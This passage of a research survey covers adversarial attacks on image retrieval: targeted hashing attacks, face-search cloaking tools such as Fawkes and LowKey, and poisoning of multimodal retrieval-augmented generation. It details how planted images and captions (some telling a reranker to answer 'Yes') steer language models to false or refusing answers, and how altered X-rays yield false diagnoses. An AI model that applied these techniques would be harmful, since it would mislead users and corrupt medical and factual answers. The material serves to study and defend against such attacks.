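| Unaltered, scored on its own class | 51.0 | 62.7 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

The altered queries retrieved images of the attacker's class more reliably than ordinary photographs retrieved images of their own, probably because an ordinary photograph's code can lie at the edge of its class, while the vote produces a code near the middle. Three voters were enough to outperform ordinary queries at every code length. The attack also worked for classes absent from the hashing network's training data, but less well, with an mAP of 55.1 at 48 bits.

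### Learning the target code

DHTA took almost six seconds per image on MSCOCO, too slow to alter queries as people submit them. In *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, ProS-GAN, to produce the altered image in a single pass. A second network learns to produce a target code for each class that is close to the codes of relevant images and far from those of irrelevant ones.

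With 32-bit codes on MSCOCO, ProS-GAN reached an mAP of 71.7 for the attacker's class, compared with 63.2 for DHTA, and took 0.005 seconds per image after training. Nearly all of the gain in mAP came from the better target code. ProS-GAN's learned codes scored 71.9 when used directly as queries, compared with 64.4 for DHTA's voted codes. ProS-GAN was faster, but its changes to the images were about three times as large on average, which reduced image quality somewhat.

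ProS-GAN also transferred better than DHTA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered images to attack an AlexNet hashing model, then tested them on a VGG-11 model with a different code length. ProS-GAN raised the mAP for the attacker's target class by 8.8 points over unaltered queries, while DHTA raised it by 0.5. With full access to the VGG-11 model, ProS-GAN raised it by about 22 points.

### Defences for hash codes

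The vote is useful to defenders as well. In *CgAT*, Wang, Lin and Li (2022) give each training image a centre code. If $m_P$ is the mean code of the related images and $m_N$ that of the unrelated ones, their formula reduces in the simplest case to

$$b^*=\mathrm{sign}(m_P-m_N)$$

Suppose the unrelated images in the cat example have a mean code of (0, 1/2, 0, 0). Subtracting this from the cats' mean code gives (1, −1/6, −1, 1/3), so the centre code becomes (1, −1, −1, 1). Most cat images have a 1 in the second position, but a 1 there is even more common among the other images, so the centre code has a −1 there.

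During adversarial training, the attack then moves each image's code away from the centre code, and the weight update moves it back towards the centre code. Wang, Lin and Li report average improvements of 18.6%, 12.4% and 11.6% over the earlier defence, ATRDH, on three image collections. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) uses similar adversarial training, with codes called mainstay codes in place of centre codes.

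Such results depend on how strong the test attacks are. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) identifies a weakness in the usual attack loss, which sums the continuous outputs for all the bits. Lowering an output from −0.7 to −0.9 counts as much as lowering it from 0.1 to −0.1, though only the second change flips a bit. An attack that focuses on the bits it has not yet flipped is a harder test.

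Detecting adversarial images leaves the network unchanged. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) observes that good hashing puts each class in a tight group of codes. An untargeted attack pushes an image out of its group, usually into the empty space between classes. With 64 bits and many classes, about half the bits of the image's new code will match any given class's code by chance. The Hamming distance between the two codes averages 32 bits with a standard deviation of 4, so it should fall between 20 and 44 in 99.7% of cases.

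That range is for a single class. With 1,000 classes, about one would be closer than 20 bits by chance, though even 19 bits is far if ordinary images lie within a few bits of their class. Distance alone would probably miss a successful targeted attack such as DHTA, because the altered query's code lies in the middle of a real class. The paper combines distance with two other criteria.

### Recent attacks and codes shared by images and text

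*DiffHash* (2025) is another targeted attack, in which text guides a diffusion model that alters the image. *DarkHash* (2025) plants a backdoor in a hashing network without needing the network's original training data. *Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval* (2024) applies backdoors to cross-modal hashing, in which images and texts share one set of codes.

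Majority voting would also work for cross-modal hashing. An attacker could create the binary version of an adversarial hub by taking the majority value of each bit across the codes of 100 written queries, then altering an image so that its code matches the result.

How many queries such a hub could attract depends on how balanced the codes are. If each bit is 1 for half of all the queries, every possible code has the same average distance from them, K/2, so a universal hub would be no closer on average than any other item. Wang, Lin and Li note that some hashing methods already train for balanced codes. But balance over the whole collection gives little protection against a hub for one subject, because queries on that subject still agree on many of their bits.

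## Perturbations that hide photographs from face search and reverse image search

People who appear in photographs can also use the attacks on image search described in the previous section. Before posting a photograph, they can alter it to try to move its embedding away from those of their other photographs, so that a search for their face doesn't find it.

### How face search works

A face search service needs a face encoder and a gallery of photographs to search, usually collected from the web. Developers train the encoder to give two photographs of the same person similar embeddings. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger et al., 2020) cites a report that the company Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion online photographs. For each photograph, the software finds the face, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, crops the image to the face, and encodes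 the crop, which is often only 112 × 112 pixels. When someone submits a new photograph, the service encodes it in the same way and returns the gallery faces with the nearest embeddings.

*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) sorts protection tools by the stage of face recognition they disrupt. Some tools can spoil a recogniser's training by altering a person's photographs so that it learns the wrong features for their name. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used this method to cut a recogniser's accuracy on protected people to 8%, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. But the method works only if the service trains on the altered photographs, and *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) points out that large services use a ready-made encoder instead.

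With a ready-made encoder, the owner aims to hide a stored photograph. The altered photograph enters the gallery in the wrong place, so a search with a clean picture from a security camera doesn't find it. In the reverse case, the altered photograph is the query. The service already has clean photographs under the person's name, and someone searches with an altered one, perhaps from an anonymous dating profile, to find out who it shows.

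### Fawkes

Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes mainly to spoil training. For each photograph $x$, it picks a photograph $x_T$ of a very different-looking person and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_T)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)<\rho$$

The perturbation budget ρ is 0.007, measured in DSSIM, a measure of visible difference. A recogniser trained on the altered photographs associates the user's name with a region near another person. An unaltered photograph of the user still lands in the user's true region, where somebody else is now the closest match. This works only if the recogniser has other people near that region. Protection was only 68% when the recogniser could recognise two people, but over 99% when it could recognise more than six.

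Shan and colleagues altered 50 photographs of one co-author, uploaded them to three commercial face recognition services and then submitted 32 unaltered ones. Microsoft Azure failed to recognise the co-author in all 32, Amazon Rekognition failed in 34% of them and the Chinese service Face++ failed in none. When the perturbations were computed with an adversarially trained encoder, none of the services recognised the co-author in any unaltered photograph.

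### LowKey

LowKey aims to hide stored photographs. It has no target person and simply pushes the altered photograph $x'$ away from the original on $n$ surrogates at once:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

$A$ finds and crops the face, so the perturbation takes that step into account. $G$ blurs the image, which favours smooth changes that survive processing, and LPIPS penalises visible differences. Cherepanova and colleagues used four surrogates. They protected 100 of the 530 people in a celebrity collection and, for the Amazon test, added a million photographs of strangers. A second test used full-size photographs of ten people. The table gives the share of clean queries for which the service found the right person:

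| Service | Unaltered | Fawkes | LowKey | Full-size, unaltered | Full-size, LowKey at its strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 32.5% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its own test, which involved one person and a gallery of 50 images. A police officer looking through 50 candidates would have found Fawkes users almost as often as anyone else. LowKey did much better, but its protection was weaker on photographs of the size people actually post.

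Fawkes and LowKey both leave visible traces. *Oriole* (2021) reports wrinkles, shadows and purple spots on high-resolution photographs altered with Fawkes, and LowKey changes the texture of skin. Making LowKey's changes somewhat fainter raised the rate at which Amazon's top 50 results included a correct match from 2.4% to 17.2%.

### The asymmetry argument

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no tool of this kind can protect people for long, because the service moves last. Their argument has four premises:

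1. A posted photograph is fixed. Once a service has copied it, the owner can't improve the perturbation. In one experiment, a user had altered half of their photographs with the original Fawkes and half with a stronger update. The update alone made an encoder fail on every clean photograph, but with the mixture it failed on only 6%.
2. Faces change slowly, so old photographs stay useful. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research in which photographs of people at 20 served to recognise them at 30.
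3. The service can adapt to a known tool. They ran photographs of 265 people through Fawkes and LowKey, then trained an encoder to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. Before this training, it misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for others. Afterwards, protected users fared no better than the average person.
4. Even a service that knows nothing about the tool can wait for a better encoder. The updated Fawkes failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month before the update. LowKey still fooled MagFace, but against a version of CLIP adapted to faces it caused errors in only 16% of cases.

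A perturbation must therefore defeat every encoder the service will ever use, while each new encoder only has to resist perturbations that already exist. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the idea that this is an arms race. A service that can defeat the old perturbations can keep using the old photographs and ignore newer photographs.

The first three premises seem solid. The fourth is a forecast, and the evidence for it is more mixed. In a test with ordinary image classifiers, perturbations that completely fooled four models from around 2015 had little effect on a transformer from 2020, which still had the right label among its top five for 86% of the altered images. But the face results depend on a CLIP model that the researchers adapted themselves, and they knew of no face recognition service built on CLIP. The adapted model was also slightly less accurate on clean photographs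 than the best recognisers. A service could avoid this loss of accuracy by running the adapted model only when its main one finds no confident match.

Most people already have clean (unaltered) photographs online, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one in the gallery was enough to break the protection. Shan and colleagues suggest creating a second account with decoy pictures, altered to resemble the user's clean photographs in the embedding space, to draw matches away from the user. This kept protection above 87% while less than 31% of the user's photographs were clean. *Ulixes* (2020) describes *FoggySight* as a scheme in which volunteers upload such decoys to protect other people. A service can avoid decoys by matching only against photographs from before these tools existed.

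### When the photograph matters only for a week

Suppose a journalist posts a photograph on Monday and needs to avoid recognition only until Friday. The perturbation has to defeat only the encoder in use that week, because a better encoder next year would come too late to do harm. The fourth premise and the slow ageing of faces therefore don't matter in this case.

Adaptation can still defeat the protection. The training in the third premise took only 500 steps of 32 photographs each, so a service could finish it before the journalist posts anything. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a possible countermeasure, a secret random element for each user that would stop a service from learning from other people's altered photographs. They call its design an open problem and add that a service could defeat it anyway by waiting. That objection doesn't apply to the journalist, so such a tool could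 give short-term protection to someone with no clean photographs in the gallery.

Deleting a photograph does not reliably end the risk of being identified from it, because the service may have kept a copy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a person who alters a query photograph has the advantage, because the service must commit to its defence first. But anyone who saves the altered photograph can submit it again to a later encoder, which may recognise the person.

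A tracker may be able to find protected photographs without a new encoder, by adding every photograph they recognise to the gallery and then searching again. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*. Against it, CLIP2Protect, which adds computer-generated makeup, protected fewer than 20% of photographs. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the protected photographs to one another. If two photographs each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same target face, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, so finding one can expose the other. Fan and colleagues' own method varies the target and penalises resemblance to earlier outputs, which raised protection by more than 40%.

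### Reusable masks, makeup and filters

Fawkes and LowKey compute a new perturbation for every photograph, which took 54 and 32 seconds respectively on a graphics processor. A reusable mask has to be computed only once per person. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, a system that makes such a mask from one photograph. FaceCloak generates eight synthetic pictures of the user with different poses and lighting. It then finds one mask that moves all eight away from the most similar face in a gallery and towards the least similar. The user can then add the mask to any later photograph.

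In a test with 500 people and 10,000 photographs of strangers, the right person was not the first result for 85% to 88% of queries masked with FaceCloak, depending on the surrogate model. The best earlier reusable masks reached 77% to 82%. The comparison somewhat favours FaceCloak because it allows changes of up to 32/255 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely detailed areas, above the nominal budget of 8/255.

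Reusing a mask also creates a weakness. Anyone who obtains the clean and masked versions of one photograph could subtract the clean version to recover the mask, then remove most of it from the other photographs. The tracker Fan and colleagues describe might also work well, since one mask pushes every photograph in a similar direction.

Other methods make visible changes that look natural. AMT-GAN and DiffAM add makeup copied from another picture. Yahn and colleagues note that people who don't wear makeup may not want this. *AuraMask* (2026) develops attractive photo filters that also hinder recognition, on the view that people won't use a protection they dislike.

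### Why published success rates are too high

Many recent papers report protection above 90%. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined thirteen methods and found that most tests gave the recogniser the whole photograph or a rough box around the face instead of the standard crop that real services use. The standard crop samples the face at a different scale and at different points, which can destroy a finely tuned perturbation.

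They scored the same altered photographs both ways, first on four recognisers from 2016 to 2019 that also served as surrogates, each tested only on photographs made without it, and then on three newer ones that no attack had used. A photograph counted as protected if it no longer matched its own unaltered version:

| Protection | Older recognisers, whole photograph | Older recognisers, standard crop | Newer recognisers, whole photograph | Newer recognisers, standard crop |
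|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transfer attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, optimised through the crop | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack concentrated on the face | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, optimised through the crop | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Optimising through the crop, as LowKey did in 2021, recovers much of the loss. The last row is also relevant to the asymmetry argument, because perturbations made only on older recognisers still worked 84% of the time on newer ones. A newer encoder is therefore not automatically resistant. However, the newer recognisers are closely related to the older ones, and none had trained on altered photographs.

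Parlayıcı and colleagues found a second error in tests where the altered photograph is supposed to match a chosen stranger. Ten of the thirteen papers used the same similarity thresholds, which suit cropped faces. Whole photographs of different people score higher, partly because they share backgrounds and framing, so too many pairs count as matches. With corrected thresholds, success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. (DiffAM's own paper reports 75.8%, a figure that Parlayıcı and colleagues could not reproduce.)

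The attacks also protected fewer photographs on commercial services than in the laboratory. The standard attack protected 72% of photographs in the usual laboratory test but 13% on Face++. Two attacks that protected 100% and 72% in the laboratory protected 18% and 8% on Amazon Rekognition. Optimising the perturbations through the cropping step raised protection on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points for the two attacks.

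### Removing the protection

A service can also clean photographs with the compression and purification methods described in the section on defences, but simple cleaning did little against the early tools. Fawkes still protected over 98% of photographs after blurring, and JPEG compression raised Amazon's top-50 rate against LowKey only from 2.4% to 3.8%.

Generative purifiers are a greater threat, although the clearest results concern image generation and editing. *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that the purifier DiffPure, at its default setting, defeated perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reports that shrinking or compressing a portrait can disable protection against face-editing software. Its removal method, TIP-RSR, uses such changes to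 suppress the perturbation and then restores the lost detail. A face search service has an easier task than a face editor because it needs only a usable embedding, not a good-looking picture.

Some protections are built to survive cleaning. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional avatars, tested its protection against 49 transformations, including face restoration and social-media compression. On average, a recogniser matched the avatar to the person in 0.44% of cases. Here too, a fainter perturbation was easier to remove, with matches in 4.83% of cases on average and 15% under the strongest cleaning.

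### Reverse image search

General reverse image search often looks for copies of the same picture. If someone downloads an altered photograph and searches with it, the perturbation cannot hide the posted copy, because the query and the posted copy have the same embedding in any encoder. The perturbation can only separate the altered photograph from unaltered copies and from other pictures of the same subject.

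No published test appears to show whether owners can hide stored photographs from a live service such as Google Images. The nearest evidence concerns query images, where the universal pattern from the previous section seemed to disrupt Google's results. Tolias and colleagues disguised queries because search companies keep them, and quoted a Google help page saying that Google might store uploaded pictures for seven days. Their disguise almost always failed on an encoder it was not made for, and anyone outside the search company would have to make it on a different encoder from the company's.

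### What a user can expect today

A carefully designed tool can make some face searches fail, but the user cannot check which ones. The commercial tests above used services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. They did not include Clearview AI or PimEyes, a public face search engine, so the success rates may not apply to either.

Perturbations most plausibly protect people who have few photographs online and have altered all of them. When Cherepanova and colleagues cut the number of full-size photographs per person from about 17 to five, Amazon's top-50 rate fell from 32.5% to 11%. Shan and colleagues advise users to remove their names from other people's pictures and to ask websites to delete unaltered ones. These steps also help if the perturbation later fails.

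Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal limits on face recognition more than better perturbations. They also warn that the tools can do harm, because people who would otherwise have stayed offline may trust the protection and post photographs, which a service can keep after the protection stops working.

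## Poisoned images in retrieval-augmented generation

In the searches described so far, a person looks at the results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model uses the results to write an answer, which may be all the user sees. For example, a shop's AI assistant might search a catalogue of pictures and captions to answer "What colours does this chair come in?" To make the assistant name a wrong colour, an attacker has to get a false item into the search results and then get the model to base its answer on that item.

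### Two conditions for a false answer

The attack must meet a retrieval condition and a generation condition. The search has to pass the attacker's item to the model, and the model has to give the answer the attacker wants. The overall success rate is therefore

$$P(\text{false answer})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

If the item reaches the model for eight questions out of ten (0.8) and the model repeats the falsehood for half of those (0.5), the attack succeeds on four questions out of ten (0.4). The formula leaves out the rare cases in which the model gives the attacker's answer without seeing the item.

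An attack can meet one condition almost perfectly and still fail the other. Shereen and colleagues made universal images that led a model to reply "I will not reply to you!" nearly every time it received one. But as described earlier, these images never ranked first on the encoder GME, so a system that used only the top result would never have passed them to the model. In one test in *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the false items reached the model for 99.8% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 23%.

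Passing several items to the model instead of one raises the first factor, because a false item is more likely to be retrieved, but it can lower the second, because genuine items may be retrieved too and contradict the false one. If moving from one item to five raised the first factor from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowered the second from 0.5 to 0.3, their product would fall from 0.40 to 0.29. If the second factor fell only to 0.45, the product would rise to 0.43. An attacker can avoid this contradiction by adding enough false items to fill all the retrieved places.

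Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list. Reranking makes an attack less likely to succeed when the poisoned item ranked highly because of an unusual embedding and the reranker scores it as irrelevant. It can also move a convincing fake higher in the list.

Attackers can meet the two conditions by changing either the database or the query. If they can add poisoned items to the database, every user who asks a targeted question may get a false answer. If they cannot, they can still alter the image that accompanies a question, though this affects only that question.

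### One false picture per question

Ha and colleagues poisoned databases of captioned images, which the system searched with written questions. They used questions from the MultimodalQA and WebQA benchmarks that the models could not answer without a search. The databases seem to have been small, because they consisted of the items linked to these questions, one per question on MultimodalQA and often two on WebQA.

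The attacker added one captioned picture per question. In the weaker attack, the attacker knew nothing about the models, and used GPT-4 to write a false caption, such as one that put a celebrity in a white dress instead of a black one, and Stable Diffusion to draw a matching picture. In the stronger attack, the attacker also had the weights of the CLIP encoder and altered the picture to bring its embedding closer to the question's.

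The table gives the results with LLaVA, an open vision-language model, as both reranker and answering model. With reranking, the search first fetched five candidates:

| Attacker and reranking | MultimodalQA, item reached the model | MultimodalQA, attacker's answer | WebQA, item reached the model | WebQA, attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access, no reranking | 36% | 22% | 58% | 19% |
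| No access, reranking by picture | 43% | 37% | 60% | 20% |
| No access, reranking by picture and caption | 55% | 40% | 68% | 20% |
| Encoder access, no reranking | 89% | 57% | 99.8% | 23% |
| Encoder access, reranking by picture | 61% | 47% | 90% | 22% |
| Encoder access, reranking by picture and caption | 74% | 49% | 96% | 23% |

Reranking reduced the success rate of the optimised images on MultimodalQA but nearly doubled that of the plain fakes. The search often ranked a plain fake in the top five but not first, and the reranker then moved it up because it seemed to answer the question.

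False pictures influenced the model's answers almost as much as true ones. When the attacker had access to the encoder and there was no reranking, the model gave the attacker's answer about 64% as often as it received the false picture. Before the attack, the model received the right picture for 83% of the MultimodalQA questions and answered 59% of the questions correctly, a ratio of 71%.

Ha and colleagues attribute the low success on WebQA to genuine evidence, because the model received two items and only one was false. This can explain only part of the result, since a genuine item accompanied the false one for at most about 22% of questions when the false item's retrieval rate was 99.8%. A simpler explanation is that the system was bad at WebQA, where it answered only 26% of questions correctly before the attack.

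The images optimised for CLIP also worked on two other encoders, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Some of this success probably came from their content, because fake images that weren't optimised also lowered retrieval of the right items on OpenCLIP by up to 45.6% and accuracy by up to 22.4%.

### One image that spoils every answer

Ha and colleagues also tried to disrupt the answers to all questions at once. The attacker had access only to the encoder and added five images aimed at the average question, like the universal hubs in the section on topping thousands of searches. Each image had a caption claiming that it was relevant to every query and telling the reranker to answer "Yes". On MultimodalQA, the share of questions for which the right item reached the model fell from 83% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell from 59% to 9%. Reranking did not help, probably because the five images usually took all five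 candidate places.

An attacker with the weights of the encoder, the reranker and the answering model needed only one image to make the model output "sorry", even when genuine evidence was retrieved alongside it. On WebQA, accuracy fell from 26% to 0.4% with LLaVA, and to zero in one set-up with Qwen-VL-Chat. The paper's headline claim that one item can reduce accuracy to 0% comes from this last result.

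These results are close to a worst case because the attacker seems to have optimised the images on the test questions. The images also began as random noise, so an employee looking through the database would probably notice them. The encoder-only images transferred poorly to other encoders, as universal hubs usually do.

### Larger databases

A false item has to outrank more competitors in a larger database. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested its attack on databases of 481,782 and 335,135 image–text pairs, adding five false pairs for each target question. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time in the larger database. Five false pairs can fill a short list of results, but if the system retrieves more than five, genuine items also appear.

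*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) manipulated the answer to a target question by adding a single item built to meet both conditions. Ha and colleagues note that earlier multimodal attacks mostly assumed that the user uploads a picture, so the system compares pictures with pictures. That should make it easier for an attacker who can guess the uploaded picture to get a poisoned item retrieved, since two similar pictures can have a cosine similarity close to 1.

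Newer work focuses on making the falsehood believable. *Vis-Poison* (2026) edits a picture so that it appears to support a false answer. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested five language models and got clinically plausible but wrong answers, which a doctor would probably find harder to catch than absurd ones.

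### False pages among scanned documents

Some systems store each page of a document as a picture, which preserves its charts and tables. Shereen and colleagues added one altered page to collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages. They started with a page that was irrelevant to every question and used a budget of 8/255. Their loss contains both conditions:

$$L=\lambda_R\Big(\sum_{q\in Q^-}s(q,x')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}s(q,x')\Big)+\lambda_G L_G$$

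Here $s(q,x')$ is the search score of the altered page $x'$ for question $q$. The first part raises that score for the targeted questions $Q^+$ and lowers it for the others, $Q^-$. $L_G$ is small when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer to targeted questions and the right answer to the rest. The researchers set $\lambda_R=2$ and $\lambda_G=1$.

When the attack targeted one question, the altered page always ranked first in the 1,000-page collection on CLIP and nearly always reached the top five on the newer encoders, GME and ColPali. It never appeared for unrelated questions. One image could also carry different false answers to two unrelated questions. It ranked first for both questions on CLIP, and for 40% to 60% of the questions on GME and ColPali.

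Without the models' weights, the attacker did much worse. Images optimised on other models never reached the top five. The researchers also asked two commercial image generators to draw a picture that would bring about the false answer:

| Generator | Ranked first | Similarity of the answer to the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60–100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 20–40% | about 0.6–0.9 |

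A similarity of 1 means the model repeated the attacker's answer word for word. Images that failed to transfer scored about 0.46, so Gemini's pictures seem to have met the retrieval condition while barely influencing the answer. GPT-5's pictures influenced the answer more but ranked first less often. When the attacker targeted five related questions at once, drawn pictures almost never ranked first.

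### When a page has many vectors

ColPali, as an earlier section explained, adds up the best match on the page for each part of the question. With $q_i$ for the vector of each word or word piece and $x_j$ for the page's vectors, roughly one per small patch of the picture, the score is

$$s(q,x)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i\cdot x_j$$

An attacker can therefore use different parts of the page to match different words. Suppose a question has two word vectors at right angles. A page with a single vector can score at most 1.41 in total, by lying halfway between them with a cosine of 0.71 to each. A page with two vectors could match each word separately and score 2. If a genuine page scores 0.8 on each word, or 1.6 in total, only the page with two vectors could outrank it.

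This makes it harder to target many questions, because the page needs a good match for every word in all of them. For a group of five related questions, the altered page ranked first 80% to 88% of the time on CLIP but only 12% to 20% on ColPali. The attack also did worse on the generation condition. With one targeted question, the average similarity between the generated answers and the attacker's was 0.55 to 0.80 when the attacker optimised the page for ColPali, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for GME.

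Storing many vectors per page does not fully explain ColPali's resistance. The attack did little better against GME, which stores one vector per page, reaching 20% to 24% on the five related questions. When Shereen and colleagues averaged ColPali's vectors into one per page and one per question, the universal image still came first for only 5% of questions. The protection also varies with the collection. Among the 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports, an image aimed at one question ranked first every time on all three encoders.

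### Altered X-rays

An attacker who can alter the user's image doesn't need to add false items to the database, because retrieving a true item about something else can do the same harm. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that take a chest X-ray, retrieve the five closest written reports and use them to write a new one. The database for each task held 1,000 reports of a disease and 1,000 normal ones. The attack aimed to make the system diagnose a healthy patient with pneumonia or edema. They suggest insurance fraud as a motive.

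The attack pulls the X-ray's embedding $v$ towards disease reports $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and away from the correct report $t_0$. With all embeddings at length 1, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(v\cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(v\cdot t_k/\tau)+\exp(v\cdot t_0/\tau)}$$

This is the contrastive training loss with the wrong reports in place of the correct match. Shang and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.07. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 for one disease report and 0.4 for the correct report, the loss is 1.64. Swapping the two values lowers the loss to 0.21.

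The attacker did not have access to the target encoder, so the attack used several surrogate encoders, both medical and general. It penalised differences between the surrogates' gradients to favour image changes that affected all of them in the same way. It then refined each image on surrogates held out of the first stage.

The table gives the share of 100 healthy X-rays that produced a pneumonia report, with LLaVA-Med writing the reports. The last column shows the better of two older transfer attacks:

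| Target encoder | Medusa, 2/255 | Medusa, 8/255 | Medusa, 32/255 | Older attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| MONET | 14% | 63% | 87% | 2% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48% | 66% | 93% | 31% |

All the methods fooled PMC-CLIP easily, so Medusa's advantage shows on the other two encoders. The paper's headline figure of over 90% requires the largest budget, 32/255, where the average across the three encoders is 93%. At 8/255 the average is 76%. Even at 32/255, the averages were only 82% or 83% for edema, and for pneumonia when a general-purpose model wrote the reports. A language model judged these results, and in a separate check it agreed with medically trained annotators on 96.6% of reports.

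The database also made the attack easier than it might be in a hospital. Half of the reports described the target disease, so the embedding only had to move into a large region. Steering the system towards a rare disease that only a handful of reports describe would probably be harder.

*HV-Attack* (2025) likewise changes only the image a user submits. The change is meant to make the search return irrelevant items, which makes the answer worse without steering it towards a particular false claim.

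### How poisoned text compares

Attackers can meet both conditions more easily with text, because a passage can address the question directly and state the false answer. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to write such passages. The reward rose when a passage outscored the best genuine one on a surrogate encoder and contradicted its facts, and fell when the passage merely repeated the question. With one passage per question, the best model's passage ranked first for 89% of questions on a commercial encoder from Cohere and 68% on a reranker, averaged over eight collections. In a test of 100 questions, the accuracy of two answering models fell from 70% to about 30%, and giving them up to ten passages did not help.

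These passages transferred far better than the altered document pages, probably because they were actually about the question. Any good encoder should score a relevant passage highly, but a pixel pattern may exploit a weakness in only one encoder. *ToxicRAG* (2026) includes a hand-picked example in which the passage also addresses conflicting evidence. It says that records once listed Greg Wise as Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, then claims that newly found archives correct the error. The model answered "Hugh Grant".

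Text alone is not always enough to poison a multimodal system. In the system Ha and colleagues attacked, the search compared questions only with the pictures, so a false caption could not get an item retrieved. The caption could still mislead the reranker and the answering model, so they paired it with a matching picture.

### Defences tested on whole systems

Reranking is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. Ha and colleagues optimised one image against the encoder, the reranker and the answering model together. This reduced accuracy on MultimodalQA from 51% to 23% with LLaVA reranking by image, and from 46% to 3% with Qwen-VL-Chat.

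Ha and colleagues tested a check that flags items whose caption and picture have unusually different CLIP embeddings. With a threshold that would reject 5% of genuine items, it caught none of the poisoned ones. This is unsurprising for the plain fakes, since the attacker made each picture to fit its false caption. A second detector, which looked for odd text or signs of a perturbation, caught 10% of the plain fakes and 3% to 7% of the optimised images, hardly better than flagging items at random.

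The hub scanners in the section on score corrections would also have trouble, because most of these items target a single question.

Shereen and colleagues tested passing five pages to the model instead of one, which stopped attacks designed for a single page. They then optimised the image alongside four other pages, using a tenth of the collection. On CLIP, the similarity between the model's answers and the attacker's recovered to between 0.54 and 0.57, about half its original level. On GME and ColPali it stayed near zero, so the extra pages still helped there. Rewording the questions had little effect on any attack except one on ColPali, where the altered page ranked first 20% of the time, down from 60%.

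They also had a vision-language model judge each answer. The table gives the share of manipulated answers that the judge accepted as relevant to the question, for attacks on one question:

| Judge | Attacker ignores judges | Attacker optimises against other judges | Attacker optimises against this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 1% | 1% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 22% | 20% | 99% |

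Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge does not make the system more robust, but the middle column suggests that one may help if the operator keeps the choice of judge secret. Two of the three judges stopped nearly every attack unless the attacker had optimised against that very model. All three judges are small, however, and an attacker who optimised against many models at once might do better.

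Cleaning the user's picture is the natural defence against Medusa. Shang and colleagues tried four methods: random resizing, coarser colours, a learned compressor and the purifier DiffPure. The attack still succeeded in 39% to 57% of cases, even though it wasn't designed to survive cleaning. An attacker who adapted to the cleaning would probably succeed more often.

Limiting who may add items would remove the access that database poisoning needs, but none of these experiments tests how well this works. Huang and colleagues exclude databases behind a firewall from their study. Shereen and colleagues point out that an insider could add a page to a company's documents, and that an outsider could publish one on a site the system collects from, such as Wikipedia. Someone with write access to the database could also insert a vector directly, without optimising an image for retrieval. A closed database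 gives no protection against Medusa, because the attacker adds nothing to it.

### Attacks on deployed systems

Ha, Shereen, Shang and their colleagues all attacked systems they had assembled from public models and datasets. None of them documents an attack on a deployed multimodal system. Shereen and colleagues mention Colette, a product that answers questions about technical documents from pictures of their pages, but did not attack it. They leave models with hidden weights to future work.

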